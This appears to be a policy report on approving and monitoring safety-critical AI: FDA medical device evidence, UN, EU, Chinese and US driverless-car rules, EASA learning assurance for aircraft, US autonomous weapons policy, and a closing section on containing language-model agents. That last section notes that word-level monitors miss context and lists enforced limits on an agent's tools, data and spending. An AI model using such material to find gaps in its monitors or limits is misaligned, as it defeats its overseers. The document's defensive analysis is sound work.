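Hospitals can learn little about most AI devices from public documents. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed FDA's summaries of 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site, and the makers of 126 had used only data collected before the evaluation. When a summary lacks a result, a buyer cannot tell whether the maker skipped the test or the result was left out.

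A larger review by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) suggests that the gap persisted. It covered 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Of the documents reviewed, 46% gave detailed performance results and 9% mentioned a prospective study to monitor the device after release. These documents date from authorisation, so they could at most describe a plan for monitoring. Makers have no general duty to publish the results of their monitoring.

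Recalls offer some evidence about devices in use. Lee and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices, with about 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorisation. The other 890 devices may also have faults, because a maker that does not measure accuracy will rarely notice a decline that would justify a recall. Before signing a contract, a hospital can ask for results from each test site, the current version's change plan and the last year of monitoring data. It can also require the maker to keep supplying monitoring data.

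## Getting a driverless vehicle approved and keeping it on the road

A driverless car that switches itself off is still standing in the street, so the rules for these vehicles have to cover how they stop as well as how they drive. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. It put largely the same technical requirements into two documents, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26).

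### What a maker has to show

Both documents require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparisons, and it is harder to measure because crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest.

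The draft guidance lets each maker choose its method and treats no single approach as better, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Each maker explains how it applies the concept, allowing for national differences. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one attempt to quantify competence, in which expert assessors record their opinion of a human driver's performance during a drive. Researchers would have to scale this up considerably to cover all of Europe's scenarios and driving cultures.

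The maker must also run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development to daily use, and submit it to an audit. It must write a safety case for each system it wants to sell. The audit covers how the company works rather than any one product, so a well-run company can still fail to get a bad product approved.

Evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Track tests use the real vehicle in a few staged situations, and road tests add uncontrolled traffic. Manufacturers have to show that their simulations are credible, and a late amendment to GTR 26 requires them to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

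After approval, the maker monitors its vehicles, investigates safety-relevant "occurrences" and reports them to the authorities. An on-board recorder helps reconstruct what happened. Under recommendations listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the recorder would store the time whenever the vehicle leaves its operating conditions or a fallback occurs, plus sensor data and vehicle movements around a collision.

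The draft that the US government published for comment in January 2026 also had rules on how the vehicle behaves. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's association, quotes several of them. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions", it must obey traffic rules, and after a crash the vehicle must remain stationary unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs otherwise. Cruise's car would have broken the last rule when it dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The Alliance objects that help can take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States, which is a fair point about a damaged car in a dark freeway lane.

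### Leaving the operating conditions and handing over control

The UN rules divide automated features into two classes, as *The UN GTR for ADS* by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT explains. ADSF-1 features rely on a *fallback user*, a person who takes over when the system prompts them, and ADSF-2 features do not.

In April 2026, SAE proposed clarifying that when a vehicle leaves its operating conditions, a feature must aim to stop it in a safe location and in compliance with traffic rules, whether or not the feature has a fallback user (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The earlier guidance said that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard, which would have included vehicles with nobody aboard to correct a bad stop. "Aim to" is still a loose requirement. It allows for a car that cannot steer to the roadside, but an authority then has to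 judge whether the design does enough to reach a safe location.

A system that relies on a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over. If the person does not respond, it must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a series of changes to the handover procedure, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

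- An advance warning to get ready would not count as the start of the handover.
- When the handover starts, the vehicle would suspend any entertainment it allows only during automated driving.
- The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately. This would replace a requirement to touch the steering wheel.
- The system would reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely.
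- If time ran out before the user was ready, the system would end the handover, bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition and tell the user why.

The last change suggests that the present text is unclear about when an unsuccessful handover ends. The steering wheel change matters too, because a correct response is better evidence of readiness than a hand on the wheel.

A user may also ask for control. The five sponsors warn that manufacturers could misread the current text as requiring the system to grant every such request. They propose granting control only to users the system judges available to drive, so that a passenger who has been asleep cannot take over just by pressing a button.

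### Different legal force

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other participating countries recognise the approval. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, but the formal notice for Regulation No. 185 sets a much later date. United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and a country can still opt out.

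GTR 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, and it does not provide for vehicle approvals. Each party is supposed to start the process of putting some or all of GTR 26 into national law. A country can vote for GTR 26 and never apply it, because a government that decides it cannot put it into law can instead send the forum written notice of the reason, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

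The forum expects to vote on the guidance for both documents in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first applicants under Regulation No. 185 may have to prepare their safety cases before the official explanation of "competent and careful" is final.

### The European Union and China

The EU has had its own approval rules since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a fixed area, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and automated valet parking. Makers must state measurable limits for the operating conditions. A vehicle that reaches one of these limits must manoeuvre into a minimal risk condition, the EU's term for a mitigated risk condition.

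These approvals are limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting the limit for valet parking, and adds technical requirements for it. The car may not exceed 30 km/h. It must avoid every collision with anything in its path in the direction of travel, whereas the general rules allow for some unavoidable crashes. If it only seems to have left its operating conditions, for example because its position estimate was briefly inaccurate, it can continue without entering a minimal risk condition.

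Valet parking is also the part of the EU rules that comes closest to a fixed test. Testers place an object in the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and near the top and bottom of a ramp, and the car has to stop. But the maker specifies the size of this "smallest relevant object", which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. A system that misses crawling toddlers could therefore pass with an object the size of a five-year-old. If the approval authority notices the problem, it can prevent this, because it sets the pass marks and can demand extra scenarios.

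China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 systems, which can prompt a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which cannot rely on a person to do so. China told the UN forum's working party that its national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

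Some of that detail covers where a vehicle should stop. A Level 3 car whose user does not take over must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside, without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Afterwards, nobody can switch automated driving back on until the car is restarted. For Level 4, the choice between a safe area, the roadside and the current lane depends on the severity of the failure. An inspector can check this order of preference more easily than the UN's "safe location".

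### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards must be objective and measurable, and they cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None specifies how an automated system should drive, so a company needs no federal approval for its software if the vehicle meets the existing standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety, but most companies recall vehicles voluntarily before they are ordered to, as Waymo did over its vehicles' handling of floods and closed lanes. Recalls can address problems that nobody foresaw, but usually only after they have occurred in traffic.

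NHTSA is also revising its guidance, which will remain voluntary. It opened a year-long call for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to publish draft chapters one at a time. Possible topics include emergency responders, remote assistance, safety cases, roadworks and behaviour after a crash.

States decide who may operate on their roads. Under a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, a company needs state authorisation before it can run driverless vehicles commercially. It has to declare that its vehicles can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated system fails. It must also supply a plan that tells police, fire and ambulance crews how to contact the company's support staff, recognise when a vehicle is in automated mode and move it off the road. The initial requirements are light because they rely on a declaration rather than a test, but the state can suspend or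 restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, without having to prove a defect in the software.

### When the traffic signals fail across a city

One way to compare these systems is to imagine a power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025, with traffic signals dark across a city where one company runs 1,000 driverless cars.

Under Regulation No. 185, the manufacturer has to foresee that traffic signals may go dark and treat this either as a condition its cars can handle or as one outside their limits. If it says the cars can handle dark signals, its safety case needs evidence that they cross such junctions as a competent and careful driver would. The cars must also avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. According to a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), ordinary waiting, such as at an unprotected turn, doesn't break this rule.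 A pause at a dark junction would probably be acceptable, but a ten-minute wait for a remote operator's answer would not.

Driverless cars also have to follow instructions from police and other road safety agents. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs includes instructions to give way, move aside or avoid a particular road. Manufacturers should therefore test the cars with an officer directing traffic where the traffic lights are out.

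If the maker excludes dark traffic signals, each car must aim to stop somewhere safe when it meets one. That could work well for one car but badly for a fleet of 1,000, and a test of a single car would not reveal the difference. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a car finds a safe place 99% of the time. If 20 cars a day normally have to stop, about one car every five days stops somewhere unsafe, and staff can fetch it. If all 1,000 stop within an hour, about ten block the road at once, even if the city has enough safe places for the rest.

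The duty to report would probably not cover much of what follows. The reporting thresholds quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation concern injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. An undamaged car that delays an ambulance for half an hour might meet neither threshold. The on-board recorder could still hold the evidence, but somebody would have to ask for it.

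Under EU rules, the maker would have similar duties to foresee the failure, show a safe response and report safety-relevant occurrences. The annual limit on registrations also makes a citywide failure smaller, because a maker could not put 1,000 cars of a new taxi model into each of several cities in the model's first year. Nobody seems to have intended this effect, and it will disappear if the EU lifts the limit for taxis as well.

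Of these rules, China's preference for stopping at the roadside would help most when traffic signals go dark, because a dark signal is not a severe failure of the car. If the user of a Level 3 car did not respond, stopping in the junction would be hard to justify. But the rules apply only once the car has begun a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Many of the cars in San Francisco were waiting for remote advice, and a maker could argue that a waiting car has not begun one.

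US federal rules do not specifically require anyone to foresee the failure or test for it. Companies must report certain crashes, and must notify NHTSA once they decide that a vehicle has a safety defect. A traffic jam without a crash may fall under neither requirement. In Texas, the emergency plan would tell a fire crew whom to call and how to move the car, but the crew won't get through if the line is busy. California went further in a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777. From July 2026, driverless cars there need a dedicated emergency phone line and a voice link to staff. When officials send an order to avoid an area, the company must direct its fleet away within two minutes. The rule applies whatever the emergency is, so it covers causes that neither the city nor the company has thought of.

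### The gaps that regulators raised in October 2026

On 6–9 October, less than four months after the vote, government and industry experts met in Sydney to plan amendments to the UN rules. Papers for the meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identify several of the problems in the example above.

The European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. It also wants to separate the responsibilities of makers from those of operators. Waymo both develops its driving system and operates its taxis, but a city bus company might buy vehicles from one firm and hire its remote staff from another. If the signals failed, each could blame the others for a backlog.

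Another Commission paper tested warning measures on a US collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Such measures could give early warning of risky driving, but not of the harm caused by a car standing still at a dark junction, because that car is not about to hit anything.

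Britain examined *remote support*, which it divides into switching off automated features, observing a fleet, giving information to a car that drives itself, and driving a car from a distance. It proposed agreeing on these definitions first, then perhaps adding requirements for what a car does when expected support does not arrive. This approach is cautious, given that the problem has already led to fire crews being blocked. A simple interim rule would require every maker to test its cars with the support link cut, whatever it calls the support.

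A second British paper raises the question of what must happen after a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition, including what the maker must record and report. Britain also found that the rules don't provide for switching a feature back on after a fault has cleared. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes. EU rules let a parked valet car leave the mitigated risk condition when a driver takes over.

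Whether a person must release a stopped car or the car can release itself matters most when many cars stop together. If a person has to spend one minute releasing each of 1,000 cars, 20 staff need 50 minutes. Letting cars release themselves after a self-check would be much faster, but the check has to detect whatever made stopping necessary. Cruise's software, for example, did not detect that a person was under the car. A sensible rule might let a car release itself if it stopped because it left its operating conditions and can confirm that those conditions are met again, but require a person to release it after any collision.

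Japan raised the issue of *end-to-end systems*, in which a single AI model handles the driving task from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. These systems can respond flexibly and work with less detailed maps. But engineers can see less of how such a model reaches its decisions, may struggle to reproduce a failure and may not find its cause. In the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the failure to how the software handled changes in the labels it gave the pedestrian. An end-to-end model may have no separate labels to examine. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and amending the rules afterwards, so it has not yet said what evidence should replace this kind of explanation.

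Under current practice, a maker that retrains a model has to validate and assess the new version again. Later in October, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate how a company manages its data, models and changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. The proposal covers organisational processes rather than technical requirements, unlike the American change plans for medical devices, which fix pass marks in advance. A company could therefore follow every process and still release a version that handles dark signals worse than the one before.

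These gaps will stay open for some time. The group that will amend the rules is due to hold its first session in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. It expects intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Safety cases or fixed tests

The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules explained that they rely on the management system, safety case and monitoring more than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An older UN rule shows what such a test looks like. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, sets out when a car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in front of it. If the other vehicle is visible for long enough and keeps a steady speed, the car must avoid a collision whenever

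time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 8.3 metres of that, and the delay before full braking takes the other 3.5. Two testers who measure the same cut-in will agree on whether the car had to avoid it.

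No comparable formula covers a dark junction where four drivers wave each other through. Regulators cannot list every such situation, and engineers can tune a car to any test they know in advance. A safety case can cover a hospital shuttle or a long-distance lorry without a separate rule for each, and the maker has to defend it against problems the regulator never listed. It can also change when evidence from vehicles in service proves a claim wrong, while amending a UN test can take years. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and vehicles, also supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026).

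The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the adoption of GTR 26 but criticized this reliance on documents and audits. "Process regulation does not establish a safety performance floor", it wrote, and the result depends on who reviews the evidence. It also complained that the rules never define how much validation is sufficient, so testing could continue indefinitely. Carmakers have an interest in lighter obligations, but the criticism is sound, as the Nimrod's safety case showed. Mutual recognition adds to the risk, because a maker could take a weak safety case to the least demanding authority and then sell the vehicle in other countries. In its October papers, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

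The Alliance would prefer measurable results in defined scenarios, which suits the American system of self-certification. These results are useful, but they do not cover situations outside the scenarios. A regulator also cannot wait for results from the road, because a new system has no crash record.

It is better to require both a safety case and a minimum set of fixed tests that no argument can replace. The EU's valet parking rules already combine the two, although they let the maker choose the size of the test object. To test how the cars handle dark traffic signals, an authority could switch off the lights at five junctions on a closed track, cut the link to the control room, send in 20 cars and time how long the last one takes to get through. It could repeat the test with a fire engine trying to pass. The authority should set the time limit itself and keep the layout of the junctions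 secret until the day of the test.

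## Approving AI in aircraft and weapons

Aviation authorities already require an aircraft to meet fixed standards, and its manufacturer to provide its own evidence, before the aircraft may fly. But their method for approving software assumes that engineers wrote it line by line.

### Why tracing code to requirements does not work

Makers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called DO-178C. Under it, engineers start from what the aircraft must do and divide it into smaller requirements until each one describes a piece of code. They trace every line of code back to a requirement and test every requirement. They have to explain or remove any code they can't trace. For the most critical software, their tests must also exercise every decision in the code.

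A neural network can pass these checks without anyone learning how it behaves. Its program consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single photograph runs nearly all of them. The network's response to the next photograph depends on millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "find the runway in rain". That requirement is also incomplete, because nobody can describe in words every way a runway might look. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that breaking down requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves.

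The agency's alternative is *learning assurance*. Engineers still trace requirements for the aircraft and the system around the model, but for the model itself they have to justify the data, the training and the tests.

### Learning assurance, step by step

The fullest published account is the concept paper that EASA issued in March 2024. It is guidance for applicants and has no binding force.

**Operating conditions.** The applicant first describes the operating conditions for the whole system, such as the airports and weather in which a landing aid will work. It then describes the AI component's conditions in more detail, adding sensor properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's limits can be narrower than the system's. If the landing aid must work in heavy rain but its network is approved only for light rain, something else on board has to handle the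 heavier rain. Occasionally the component's limits are wider, because training on darker images than the aircraft will meet can improve performance near the limit.

**Data.** The applicant sets requirements for the data's accuracy, labelling and traceability, and must show that the data are complete and representative. One way to check completeness is to divide the operating conditions into boxes and count the examples in each. There are usually far too many boxes to fill, as with the hospital shuttle's combinations of conditions. For the final performance check, EASA asks for coverage of every pair of parameters.

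Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one landing approach in 10,000 combines low sun with a wet runway, a representative set of 20,000 approaches contains about two such landings. Developers need many more to train or test on, so they must collect extra examples and correct for the excess when they estimate average performance.

EASA also requires that the test set share no data points with the training data. Taken literally, this would let applicants train on one frame of a landing video and test on the next, so an authority should ask them to reserve whole approaches, and preferably whole airports, for testing.

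**Training.** Before training, the applicant records its choice of model, the quantity that training will minimise and the performance it expects. It must then show that repeating the process gives a similar model. It must also assess any later compression, such as removing connections to fit the network on aircraft hardware. The model then stays frozen, because EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in operation.

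**Generalisation.** The applicant has to give a numerical limit on how much worse the model could be in operation than in development. Statistical learning theory offers one. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is less than

√[(*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns that type of model could fit. Take a million training images and a δ of 5%. For a very simple model with a *d* of 10, the gap is at most 1.1 percentage points. For a network with a *d* of one million, the limit is 83 points, which is useless. Bringing it down to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for large networks.

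A separate test set gives a much better limit, because the model was not fitted to it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most exp(−2*n*ε²), where *n* is now the number of independent test images. About 15,000 images are enough for a margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the network. Both limits hold only if the images seen in operation come from the same distribution as those used in development, so neither covers unexpected conditions.

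A margin of one point is also coarse by aviation's standards. Authorities generally expect a failure they class as "major" to occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and demonstrating that by the rule of three would require 300,000 hours without one. "Hazardous" and "catastrophic" failures must be rarer still. EASA says it will initially refuse learned components at the assurance levels associated with these two classes. It might therefore approve a landing aid that a pilot can check, but it would not approve a network that lands a passenger jet alone.

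Applicants test the model's robustness on edge cases within the operating conditions, on out-of-distribution inputs and on inputs chosen to fool it. If developers change the data or the training because of the results, they may need a new test set. Applicants also repeat the tests after converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, in case the conversion changed its behaviour.

The requirements for an AI component must include monitoring its operating conditions and performance, detecting unfamiliar inputs and recording data. The maker uses the recordings to keep assessing the component's safety, and investigators use them if there is an accident. A model approved for one airport may need separate approval for another, with new data for the changed conditions and another round of verification.

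EASA accepts that these steps may leave some of the model's behaviour unexplained and asks applicants to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. One possible way is runtime assurance, in which a simple backup overrides the learned controller.

### A landing aid as a trial case

In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean jointly tested an early version of the method on a neural network that finds a runway in camera images. The study did not lead to an approval. The team had to define the operating conditions, work out how errors on single images could add up to a failure during an approach, and propose a way to recognise images unlike the training data.

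The last task required a function that returns a high probability for data from the expected distribution and a low probability for other data. The function is easy to verify because nobody has to label the images. But testers have to supply the unfamiliar data, and the runway-detection experiment described earlier showed how much a monitor's success depends on which kind they choose.

A more recent trial avoids most of these problems by leaving every action to the crew. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition EASA held in September. The software organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty, and its maker says the pilot decides. EASA would probably put such a system in Level 1, where people decide and act. At Level 2 the system can act under a person's full oversight, and at Level 3 it has full authority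 and is monitored remotely or not at all.

Leaving the decision to a pilot helps only if the pilot can spot bad advice. To address this, EASA's guidance calls for tests of whether users can oversee the system. It also asks applicants to assess whether pilots will lose skills they no longer practise.

### Where aviation rulemaking stands

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act does not apply directly to aircraft, so duties such as robustness and human oversight would apply to them through these specifications.

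The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. It keeps the ban on learning in operation and initially limits how critical a system can be, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Organisations would also have to define performance indicators and detect deviations from them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments by 10 September, according to Ryan. A second proposal will connect these general rules to existing regulations for each part of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and consultation on it ended on 12 August.

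The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Read strictly, the second demand would rule out most neural networks, including one that only warns of nearby aircraft. EASA's approach is more practical, since a warning can be useful even if nobody can fully explain how the system produced it. The association also objects that a system may reach the limits of its operating conditions and produce a made-up answer without alerting the crew. This objection is stronger because an authority can test for that failure.

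Industry standards are late as well. In 2019, the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States formed a joint committee to develop ED-324/ARP6983, which is meant to give makers an accepted process for developing and certifying products with machine learning. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's annual report (2026), published that June, still listed the standard as under development.

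The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not proposed equivalent rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, favours working within existing approval processes and starting with low-risk uses. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and operate it. The FAA planned to take a direct part in applicants' projects and to ask them to disclose any use of AI early, according to Urban Air Mobility News. Working case by case lets the agency learn before it writes rules, but applicants cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024,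 still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### The US rules on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Two of them concern unexpected conditions. Under "reliable", each AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. The "governable" principle also applies when a system meets conditions outside those uses. Engineers must build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

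Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, makes these ideas more specific for weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive's main requirements are:

- **Realistic testing.** The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents who take practical countermeasures. Testers must check it again after changes.
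- **A fallback.** The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.
- **Loss of communications.** A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets by itself when the link to its operator fails.
- **Senior review.** Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and a similar group must approve them again before use.

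The review does not cover supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. If the enemy jams the radio link, the weapon cannot get operator input and its only fallback is to stop, so jamming becomes an easy way to defeat it. This gives armed forces a strong reason to want weapons that keep working without a link, and both sides in Ukraine have developed drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target.

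### What counts as human judgement

The directive's best-known sentence requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but US officials have explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgement does not require manual control. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to launch.

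This flexibility is practical because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and approving each shot by hand could get them killed. But testers cannot measure compliance with an undefined word. EASA's demand for evidence that users can oversee a system would be a useful addition.

A person's approval can also be a weak safeguard. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The battery's computer had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture. Its operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, and that training had not prepared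 crews to identify false alarms. Automation bias may have made the error more likely, but even a sceptical crew would have had little other information to check the classification against.

A commander can foresee less of what a drone will encounter when it searches for longer or over a larger area. As an invented example, suppose a drone's software would mistake certain civilian vehicles for targets, and one such vehicle enters each 10 square kilometres every 20 hours on average. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour has about a 2.5% chance of meeting one. Searching 100 square kilometres for four hours raises the chance to about 86%. The commander makes one decision in each case, but the second decision has to cover events that nobody could have known about at launch.

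The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its position on the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when, because the surroundings trigger it. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons under human supervision, with limits on their targets, duration, area and scale of use. The United States has replied that the existing law of war is adequate and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. That may be true of a particular weapon, but a ban on unpredictable weapons would still allow one that its users can show to be precise.

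### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 text of the directive was still in use in February 2026, when OpenAI's agreement with the department cited it. By then, the department's priorities had changed. In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut about half the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment and told officials to remove obstacles to adoption. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the secretary can change it, although a 2023 law requires notice to Congress.

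The strategy also called for contracts that allow any lawful use of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough. The department answered that the law and its own policy should set the limits, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An elected government has a good claim to decide how its forces fight, but it still needs tests to learn how often a model fails.

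States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Many favour banning some types and regulating the rest, much as the ICRC does. The talks require consensus, so a few military powers can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a General Assembly committee's resolution supporting the talks. Five voted against it, including Russia and the United States, though the United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2023. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the Geneva group was due to report to a review conference that November.

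### Who accepts the risk, and who creates the conditions

In civil aviation, the authority that accepts the remaining risk neither builds the aircraft nor profits from it. The authority can refuse a certificate or ground a fleet. Pilots, who share the danger, have a public say in the rules.

A defence ministry orders the weapon, tests it, approves it and uses it. Suppliers share part of the work, and the UK Ministry of Defence policy *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) calls safe and responsible AI a "shared endeavour" with them. But the people most exposed to a mistake may be civilians in another country, who have no part in the review. Cutting the number of independent testers inside the ministry matters because they are the nearest thing to an outside authority.

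Operating conditions are also easier to control in aviation than in war. An airline chooses its routes, controllers keep aircraft apart, and a crew that meets fog can divert to another airport. A commander can limit when and where a weapon operates and what types of target it attacks, and in some settings this works well. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open sea has few chances to hit a civilian. In a city, the same limits leave much more uncertainty, because people move in and out of the area after launch.

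Civil aircraft have adversaries too, such as people who jam satellite navigation near war zones, and EASA asks applicants to consider deliberate attacks. In war, though, an opponent constantly tries to create conditions that the designers did not expect, which undermines the statistics behind learning assurance. Suppose a weapon's software misidentifies one vehicle in 10,000 in tests. If the enemy discovers that a certain tarpaulin pattern causes the mistake, it can put that pattern on every lorry in a convoy. The error rate for that convoy could then approach 100%, even though the test result was accurate at the time.

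Testers can estimate the risk more accurately by giving the weapon to a skilled opposing team and recording how much time, money and inside knowledge the team needs to fool the software. They should also measure how long a fix takes. If the team succeeds in two days and a retrained model takes six months to pass its tests, commanders need a plan for using the weapon safely, or doing without it, in the meantime.

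## Applying the principle to language-model agents

A *language-model agent* uses a language model to work towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through a tool such as a web browser, an email account or a database, and reading the result. An airline chooses its routes and a commander chooses where to launch a drone, but the maker of an agent often cannot know what job a customer will give it. The same agent might write software in the morning and pay invoices in the afternoon. Whoever sets the task also sets many of the operating conditions, usually without writing them down.

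The idea of an unfamiliar input is also less clear for language models. Classifier-based scores compare an input with a known set of training examples, whereas a large language model has trained on much of the public internet. Almost any sentence resembles something in that data, but almost any long task is new as a whole. The instruction "Delete the old bookings" is ordinary English, yet it is harmless in a test database and disastrous in a live one. A monitor that examined only the words could not tell the two cases apart.

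An agent's mistakes can also take effect immediately. A doctor may catch a wrong X-ray report before treating the patient, but an agent may have already made a payment, sent an email or deleted a file by the time someone notices its mistake. Microsoft's principle of responding safely to unanticipated conditions still applies, but engineers have to design the safe response around the agent's actions.

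### Limiting what an agent can do

Suppose the hospital with the invented shuttle uses an agent to answer passengers' emails. Its operating conditions might look like this.

| Attribute | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up, change and cancel bookings; issue refunds; reply to emails | A gateway that rejects every other command |
| Data | Bookings of the passenger who wrote; no medical records | A database account that can open nothing else |
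| Spending | €40 per refund and €800 a day | The payment service |
| Deletion | None; staff can restore a cancelled booking for 30 days | The database account |
| Live systems | No passwords in files the agent can read | A separate password store |

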